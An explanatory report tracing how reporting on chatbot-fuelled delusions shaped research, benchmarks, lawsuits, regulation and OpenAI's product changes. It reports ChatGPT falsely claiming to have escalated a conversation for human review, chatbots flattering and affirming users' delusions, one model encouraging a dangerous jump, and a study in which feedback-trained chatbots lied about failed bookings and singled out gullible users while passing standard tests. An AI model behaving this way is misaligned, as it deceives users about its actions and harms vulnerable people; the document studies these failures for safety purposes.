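Steven Adler worked at OpenAI for four years, including on safety. In his October 2 post, *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) credits Hill with connecting him to Brooks, who let him analyse the transcripts. The post is therefore a documented case of her influence.

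Adler starts after the delusion ended, when Brooks told ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. It answered that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now". A few hours later it claimed that it had submitted several critical flags and that the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident". ChatGPT had made all of this up. It cannot start a human review or see whether OpenAI's automatic systems have flagged anything. Adler told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that ChatGPT was so insistent that he wondered whether OpenAI had added the ability since he left. He asked the company, which confirmed that it had not.

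Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team himself, though the false assurance could easily have stopped him from reporting the problem. The team first explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him, then sent general advice about hallucinations. According to the Times, an agent eventually acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards".

Adler also ran classifiers, which are programs that label messages for particular qualities. OpenAI had developed and released them earlier that year as part of research with MIT. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness. Adler concluded that OpenAI had tools that could have caught the problem but had not connected them to anything that would act on it.

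The second figure is more informative because a chatbot helping with a recipe may also agree with its user most of the time, but it probably wouldn't keep telling him that he is unique. Measuring how well the classifiers identify a delusional spiral would require comparing these rates with those for ordinary conversations.

Adler wants companies to use such classifiers, staff their support teams properly and give chatbots an up-to-date list of their own features so that they stop inventing others. *AI craziness mitigation efforts* lists his further suggestions that chatbots should be slower to ask follow-up questions and should nudge users towards new chats. A new chat might help other users as Gemini helped Brooks, but only if the chatbot's memory does not carry over the old story. OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that its responses to people in distress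 had since improved.

### How news stories became test scripts

Other researchers tested models with simulated users and drew many of their scenarios from reported cases. Tim Hua, who wrote the Alignment Forum post that quotes ChatGPT's words to Torres, tested eleven models in August 2025. Another model, Grok-4, played nine fictional users whose mental health got worse over 12 messages, and it also graded the replies. Hua had three of the users believe they had made discoveries in mathematics or science, because people in news reports often believed this. Three others were interested in simulation theory, which Hua chose because it had produced strong flattery in his early trials, though he noted that Torres had asked about it too.

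DeepSeek-V3 was by far the worst of the eleven models. When a user said he would jump off a peak to see if he could fly, it encouraged him to do it. GPT-4o pushed back about as little on average, but it did so more towards the end, as the users began to endanger themselves. GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o, and Kimi K2 did not go along with the delusions at all. The scores date from mid-2025, and they rely on Grok-4's grading, which no clinician checked.

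In Sam Paech's Spiral-Bench, also from August 2025, a model plays an overeager "seeker" who starts out curious and ends up ranting about delusional beliefs. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) introduced psychosis-bench. Its scripts move from ordinary use to a search for patterns, then to a fixed belief and isolation, a path its creators saw in reported cases.

In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) used a model to recombine features from 40 case reports into 30 fictional users. They also ran each user's conversations with the same distress but no delusion. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 affirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies, compared with 41% to 61% for four open models. In the conversations without the delusion, the rate stayed below 6% for all six models.

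### Does a longer conversation make a model worse?

Brooks and ChatGPT had more than 5,000 exchanges, so a test of 12 or 16 messages may miss what went wrong. *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, the April 2026 study from the City University of New York and King's College London, tested the effect of conversation length. In a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5 Instant, a researcher played Lee, a depressed, withdrawn man who comes to believe he lives in a simulation. The team then sent five models further messages from Lee, such as one about stopping his psychiatric medication. The models saw either none of the earlier conversation, the first 50 turns or all 116. Human raters who did not know which model had written each reply scored it from 0 to 3 on several kinds of risky and safe behaviour.

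GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. GPT-5.2 Instant became more cautious, with its risk score falling from 0.33 to 0.04 after 50 turns and its safety score rising from 1.71 to 2.71. Claude Opus 4.5's safety score rose from 1.96 to 2.79, then fell to 2.47 with the full conversation. The latter two models treated Lee's earlier messages as a sign that he was unwell. GPT-5.2 also apologised for earlier replies, which GPT-5 had written.

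The averages come from only 12 messages, with one reply to each, but the gap between the models is large. In the Times's test in the summer of 2025, Claude and Gemini went along with a story after fewer than 20 messages. By December, two newer models could break out of a much longer one, but Gemini 3 Pro, released in November, could not.

The study cites Hill and Freedman when it compares GPT-4o's behaviour to documented cases in which ChatGPT resisted reality checks. The study's plot came from published case reports and conversations with psychiatrists. Its simulation theme resembles Torres's case, but the researchers chose it because futuristic delusions are common in such cases, so the study's link to Hill's reporting is limited to the citation.

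### DelusionEval and the real transcripts

Every test from Hua's to the one with Lee used an invented user. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used the conversations of 18 real people who reported delusions and psychological harm. They split these into 589 histories, mostly of about 20 messages, and had each model answer every user message in turn, showing it the original conversation up to that point rather than its own earlier answers. GPT-5.1 checked the replies for 16 kinds of behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming romantic feelings. On messages that people had also labelled, this kind of automatic check was right about 78% of the time.

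| Share of replies that | Original chatbots | GPT-4o, rerun | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| showed delusional behaviour | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| were sycophantic | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| built up a personal relationship | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| facilitated harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |

GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, yet it did much better when it answered the same messages again. Moore and colleagues expected this because they had picked the worst stretches of each transcript, and a second attempt will usually look better than the worst of the first. The rerun also lacked ChatGPT's memory and system prompt. For both reasons, the rerun is the best baseline for measuring GPT-5.4's progress, and GPT-5.4 still improves on it by a large margin.

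Newer models were not always better. Grok 4.20 showed delusional behaviour in about 70% of its replies, and Claude Opus 4.7 built a relationship about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (27.0% against 13.6%). GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 were among the newest models tested, but their makers have since released others.

Longer histories made responses worse here. When Moore and colleagues put 350 more messages before a conversation, the rate of failure to discourage self-harm in a user with suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. GPT-5.4 also showed more delusional behaviour as the history grew. The two studies compared different lengths, which may explain why GPT-5.2 became safer in the study with Lee. Lee's conversation went from nothing to 116 turns, and nearly all the improvement came in the first 50. DelusionEval added hundreds of messages to conversations that were already under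 way. A model may need some history to recognise that a user is in trouble, yet become less cautious over a very long one. Opus 4.5's slip between 50 and 116 turns would fit this, but the two results also come from different models, since the study with Lee did not include GPT-5.4.

DelusionEval has closer ties to Hill's reporting than the other tests. It cites the Brooks story in its first sentence and thanks Brooks for helping to find participants. It draws on a larger collection of chat logs that includes some from people featured in widely read news stories. Jared Moore, its lead author, had commented for Hill on Torres's case in June 2025 and on Brooks's transcript in August. But he was already studying how chatbots respond to people in mental health crises, and the paper does not say that her stories prompted it.

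### A reader recognises himself

The Brooks story also reached people who were still in delusional spirals. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), an NPR report, describes a man in upstate New York who asked to go by his middle name, James. He had come to believe that ChatGPT was alive and had spent $900 on a computer setup to free it from OpenAI. He hid the plan from the company in case it shut the chatbot down.

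James still believed this when he came across the Times article. A few paragraphs in, he thought, "Oh my God, this is what happened to me." Like Gemini's answer to Brooks, the article came from outside his own conversation and laid out the whole story at once. He texted it to friends, and one wrote back, "Aw bro, that sucks." They had known that he was excited about an AI project but not how far it had gone.

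The article mentioned the Human Line, a support group that Brooks had helped found, and James got in touch. The group now has around 200 members, and James and Brooks are both moderators. James told NPR that its members disagree with him and take their time to answer, which ChatGPT never did.

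## How usage targets became an explanation for flattery, 2025 to 2026

Hill's June story also gave a commercial explanation for ChatGPT's readiness to agree. Eliezer Yudkowsky told her that OpenAI might have primed the chatbot to entertain delusions by optimising it for "engagement", meaning conversations that keep a user hooked. He said that a person slowly going insane "looks like an additional monthly user" to a corporation. Gizmodo quoted the remark in *ChatGPT Tells Users to Alert the Media*.

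Yudkowsky was right that a count of monthly users includes deluded people as well as contented ones. Allan Brooks reached the limits of the free version in the first week of his supposed discovery and paid for a $20-a-month subscription. But Yudkowsky's claim that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to raise such numbers was only a suggestion.

### What training on users' ratings can do

Hill also quoted Micah Carroll, a Berkeley doctoral candidate who had since joined OpenAI, and used a study he had worked on, according to eWeek. In the study, a chatbot told a fictional recovering addict that taking heroin was fine if it helped his work.

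Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model whose safety training made it behave well in nearly all of their scenarios. It talked to users played by another model, which also rated the replies. These users wanted support for a bad habit, help with a booking, advice on something risky or agreement with their politics. The researchers trained the chatbot towards the replies that users liked and away from those they disliked, then repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

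Within a few cycles, the chatbot was encouraging drug use, theft and violence in users who wanted encouragement. When its booking tool failed, it told users the booking had gone through. The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy scenario gullible. The chatbot learned to identify them from hints in their background descriptions and encouraged their worst ideas, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

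Standard tests mostly missed the damage. When 2% of users were gullible, the model scored the same on existing sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks as it had before training. OpenAI promised in May 2025 to test for sycophancy before each launch, but a model that harms only unusual users could pass a test built around typical ones.

Two obvious remedies also had limited success. Adding safety examples did little in the therapy scenario, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data worked better, but in the booking scenario the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of travelling instead.

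Williams and colleagues rewarded chatbots for approval, so Gizmodo's description of the chatbots as "designed to maximize engagement" is not quite right. The study had no real users, and it did not measure how long conversations continued or whether users came back. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried up to ten, the training became too unstable to make the model noticeably more harmful. The study therefore can't show that a chatbot would learn to keep misleading someone for three weeks. It is good evidence for the narrower claim that a reward for approval can teach a model to harm a susceptible minority. OpenAI added a reward of that kind in April 2025.

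### Retention, not engagement

The explanation came up again in August, in Hill and Freedman's story about Brooks. Jared Moore noticed that Lawrence, the persona ChatGPT had taken on, kept telling Brooks there was a threat and he had to act now. Moore guessed that chatbots might have learned this pattern from thrillers and film scripts, or that OpenAI's optimising for engagement had produced something like cliffhangers.

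Andrea Vallone, who led safety research at OpenAI, replied that the company optimises ChatGPT for retention, not engagement. In DT Next's reprint, she explains that OpenAI wants people to return regularly but not to use it for hours on end. This limited claim is believable because a subscriber who pays a flat fee costs OpenAI more the longer he talks, so the company had little reason to want Brooks using ChatGPT for 14 hours a day.

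But Brooks also came back every day for three weeks, which would count as success on a retention chart. Vallone's distinction rules out one motive for flattery but not the motive of getting users to return, since people may well come back to a chatbot that tells them they are brilliant.

### HH and GG

In November 2025 Hill and her Times colleague Jennifer Valentino-DeVries published an investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They reported that in early 2023 Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, had OpenAI hire an audience measurement firm to track how often people used the chatbot. He recalled that this was controversial among colleagues who cared more about impressive research. By April 2025 the rate at which people returned daily or weekly was an important measure at OpenAI.

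Engineers had built many candidates for that month's update to GPT-4o and kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then A/B tested these on some users, and a version known internally as HH won. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, thought that HH's praise was extravagant and that it tried too hard to prolong conversations. The team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem, but OpenAI released HH anyway. In its own account in May, OpenAI mentioned good A/B results and uneasy testers, but not that one of the good results was more frequent return visits.

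After the complaints, OpenAI went back to GG, the version from late March. Altman acknowledged that GG was sycophantic too, but it had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding that the company didn't want to lose. Hundreds of millions of people a day therefore kept using a sycophantic model, though a less sycophantic one than the version OpenAI had withdrawn. Brooks began his conversation about pi the following week.

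Two processes were at work in April, and commentators often treat them as one. The first is training. OpenAI found that it had given too much weight to exchanges users liked, which changed what the model learned to say. Williams and colleagues studied this process. The second is selection, which does not teach the model anything. Managers compare finished versions and release one partly because more people come back to it.

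Selection is probably the weaker of the two. Suppose five candidates differ at random in how well they bring users back. The best will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between return visits and flattery is 0.5, the winner will on average be about 0.6 standard deviations more flattering than the average candidate. Managers cannot select for flattery that none of the candidates has. But if engineers build each update on the last winner, small increases in flattery can add up.

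The remedies also differ. Better rewards can fix the training, but a company that picks versions by return rate needs someone with the authority to reject the version users return to most. OpenAI promised the second kind of remedy when it said it would let personality problems block a launch.

### What OpenAI intended

The investigation supports the charge that OpenAI accepted a risk it had been warned about, but it does not show that anyone there wanted ChatGPT to flatter people or feed their delusions. OpenAI's written rules for its models already included "don't be sycophantic", and the company withdrew HH within days. Going back to GG is harder to defend, because OpenAI knew by then what kind of fault it had.

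Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, was already alarmed in 2020 by how people in distress relied on Replika, a companion app that ran on OpenAI's technology. She told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

OpenAI's spokeswoman Hannah Wong defended tracking return visits, saying that the company aims for "healthy engagement" and that users coming back shows ChatGPT is worth returning to. That is often true, but a return visit looks the same whether the user found the last answer helpful or can't leave the chatbot alone. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because unhappy people use it more, but the result is still a reason not to treat heavy use as a sign of benefit.

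The most troubling episode came in October 2025, when OpenAI could no longer claim to be unaware of the problem. Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Gaining users doesn't necessarily require more flattery, but Turley's message suggests that managers saw a conflict between safety and growth and had set a numerical target only for growth.

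This evidence has limits. Several crucial details come from three or four employees, and some of those interviewed spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs. The Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as it disclosed in the Brooks story. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the paper had uncovered nearly 50 mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, in which nine people were hospitalized and three died. Those cases show that the harm was serious, but not how much of it came from the choice of HH or GG.

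### Regulators, lawyers and columnists

In a July 2025 brief prompted by Hill's June article, Georgetown Law had already asked what OpenAI knew about sycophancy before April 25 and who approved the update. The November investigation partly answered the first question. Georgetown Law attributed the sycophancy to training, which had taught the system to give answers that pleased the customer immediately rather than answers that helped. It also linked the launch to cuts in OpenAI's safety staff and testing time, but offered no direct evidence that these cuts had let the faulty update through.

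On December 9, 2025, a group of state attorneys general (2025) wrote to 13 AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". PYMNTS reported 42 signatories in *Dozens of State AGs Demand AI Companies Fix ‘Delusion’ Outputs by Chatbots* (2025). The letter cites Hill's June story for incidents of domestic violence and the Brooks story for "other delusional spirals". Three of the seven chatbot messages it quotes probably also come from the Brooks story, since the letter's cross-references seem to be off by two footnotes. Hill's reporting supplied part of the attorneys general's evidence of harm. They cited a local television station instead of Hill for the death of a 35-year-old Florida man, which matches Alexander Taylor's.

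To explain sycophancy, the letter cites Sharma and colleagues and OpenAI's post of May 2 for the claim that too much weight on thumbs-up ratings can make a model sycophantic "in ways unintended by the developer". Its definition of sycophancy follows the one in Georgetown's brief almost word for word, including the phrase "especially by producing", but it doesn't cite the brief. The likeliest reason for the match is that the letter's drafters had read the brief. If so, the brief was a second route by which Hill's June article reached them.

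The attorneys general asked the companies to commit to 16 changes by January 16, 2026. One was to separate "revenue optimization" from decisions about model safety, and another was to judge leaders and employees on safety outcomes as well as growth. These demands address how a company chooses what to release. The attorneys general also listed manipulating users "to increase retention" among the dark patterns they objected to, so Vallone's distinction would not have satisfied them.

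Plaintiffs' lawyers go much further on intent. In November 2025 the Tech Justice Law Project, a legal advocacy group, announced seven suits against OpenAI that accused it of putting "engagement metrics over human safety". Four concern people who died by suicide, and Brooks is one of the three surviving plaintiffs. Another is Jacob Irwin, who spent 63 days in psychiatric facilities after ChatGPT encouraged his theory of faster-than-light travel. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) in Irwin's case alleges that OpenAI and Altman designed ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic", knowing that it would make some users psychotic.

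That allegation is much stronger than the employees' accounts support, though internal documents may strengthen or weaken it. Brooks's decision to sue is not by itself evidence of Hill's influence, because he had the whole transcript before she did.

Plaintiffs have continued to make claims about design. In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and himself in Connecticut, alleged that Altman "personally overrode safety objections", according to Fortune (2025). In a June 2026 lawsuit, a mother accuses OpenAI of engineering updates to mirror users' moods and deepen their emotional engagement, according to PPC Land.

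Columnists and doctors also took up the commercial explanation. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI. Three days later, *ChatGPT's Drive for Engagement Has a Dark Side* (Olson, 2025) applied the explanation to his case. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) called engagement the chatbots' "original sin" and defined it as maximising both time used and return visits, the two measures Vallone had separated. Neither article shows that OpenAI trained its models directly on either measure.

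The blogger varunprajan argues in *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience* that some people would have become unwell without ChatGPT and others never would, but there are always people in between whose behaviour depends on the version they get. A/B tests pick up effects because of these people, so a company that relies on such tests can't easily maintain that its choices make no difference to users.

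### What the companies changed

OpenAI announced most of its changes between August and October 2025. On August 4, it said it planned to get better at detecting mental distress and to remind users to take breaks during long sessions. It released GPT-5 later that week. On August 26, the day Raine's parents sued, it published a post about improving its safeguards for people in crisis (Watwe, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). A week later, it set out a 120-day plan and said it was starting to route some sensitive conversations to its slower reasoning models, which it considered more consistent at following safety rules (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025).

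OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates the largest change to the model itself to October 3. More than 170 mental health experts had helped the company improve how its default model responds to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on October 27, reports that the new model met the company's standards in 92% of a set of difficult mental health conversations, compared with 27% for the August version of GPT-5. Clinicians' ratings were less favorable. They found 39% fewer undesirable answers than from the older GPT-4o, and they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The two tests used different conversations, but the clinicians' figure is the safer guide because OpenAI's automated test applied the company's own rules.

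From then on, OpenAI's standard safety tests for new models included emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide. The company also loosened some restrictions. Altman said in mid-October that it had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and users could again choose a friendlier personality.

Hill's inquiries may have contributed to these changes, since the Times had sent OpenAI parts of Brooks's transcript before publishing his story, and the August 4 announcement came four days before the story appeared. But the October post doesn't mention her, and Altman had received strange emails from users in March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries themselves trace OpenAI's growing awareness to those emails, the MIT study, the April update and reports circulating online. Irina Raicu, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, discussed the October post alongside Hill's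 articles but didn't show that one led to the other. The link to the Raine suit is at least as strong, since OpenAI published its post on crisis safeguards the same day as the suit.

Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, told Hill and Freedman in August 2025 that the company was trying to make Claude treat users' theories critically and express concern about mood shifts or grandiose ideas. Anthropic had already introduced a new system for this. Askell was responding to Hill's reporting, but she did not say that it had prompted the work.

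The 2026 tests found far less delusional behaviour in some newer models from both companies, such as GPT-5.4. But the tests only cover released models, so they can't show whether a company still considers how often users return when it chooses which version to release.

### Where the figure of 560,000 comes from

OpenAI estimated in its October post that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. The post gave no total, but the company had about 800 million weekly users, and 0.07% of that is 560,000, the number Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported.

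OpenAI's figure of 0.07%, or 7 in 10,000, isn't directly comparable to Scott Alexander's survey estimate of about 1 in 10,000 people a year. OpenAI was counting everyone who showed signs in one week, including people who had been ill for years, while Alexander was trying to estimate new cases over a year. OpenAI's yearly total could be anywhere from 560,000, if the same people showed signs every week, to about 29 million, if they were different people each week.

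Alexander also asked specifically about psychosis connected with AI, whereas OpenAI counted signs of illness whether or not ChatGPT had anything to do with them.

OpenAI acknowledged that false alarms are another problem. If 100 people in a million are ill, and a detector catches all of them but wrongly flags one healthy person in 1,000, it will flag about 1,100 people, of whom about 1,000 are healthy. OpenAI's detector could also miss people, because the company treated isolated delusions as a less severe signal and concentrated on psychosis and mania first. Somebody like Brooks, who spent three weeks discussing mathematics and encryption, might not have been counted.

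Some mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI was understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. But being prone to delusions is much more common than having them, so the range doesn't contradict OpenAI's estimate. Platformer welcomed the figures and hoped OpenAI would publish new ones within six months or a year to show whether its changes were reducing harm. OpenAI had already warned that future measurements might not be directly comparable because its methods would change.
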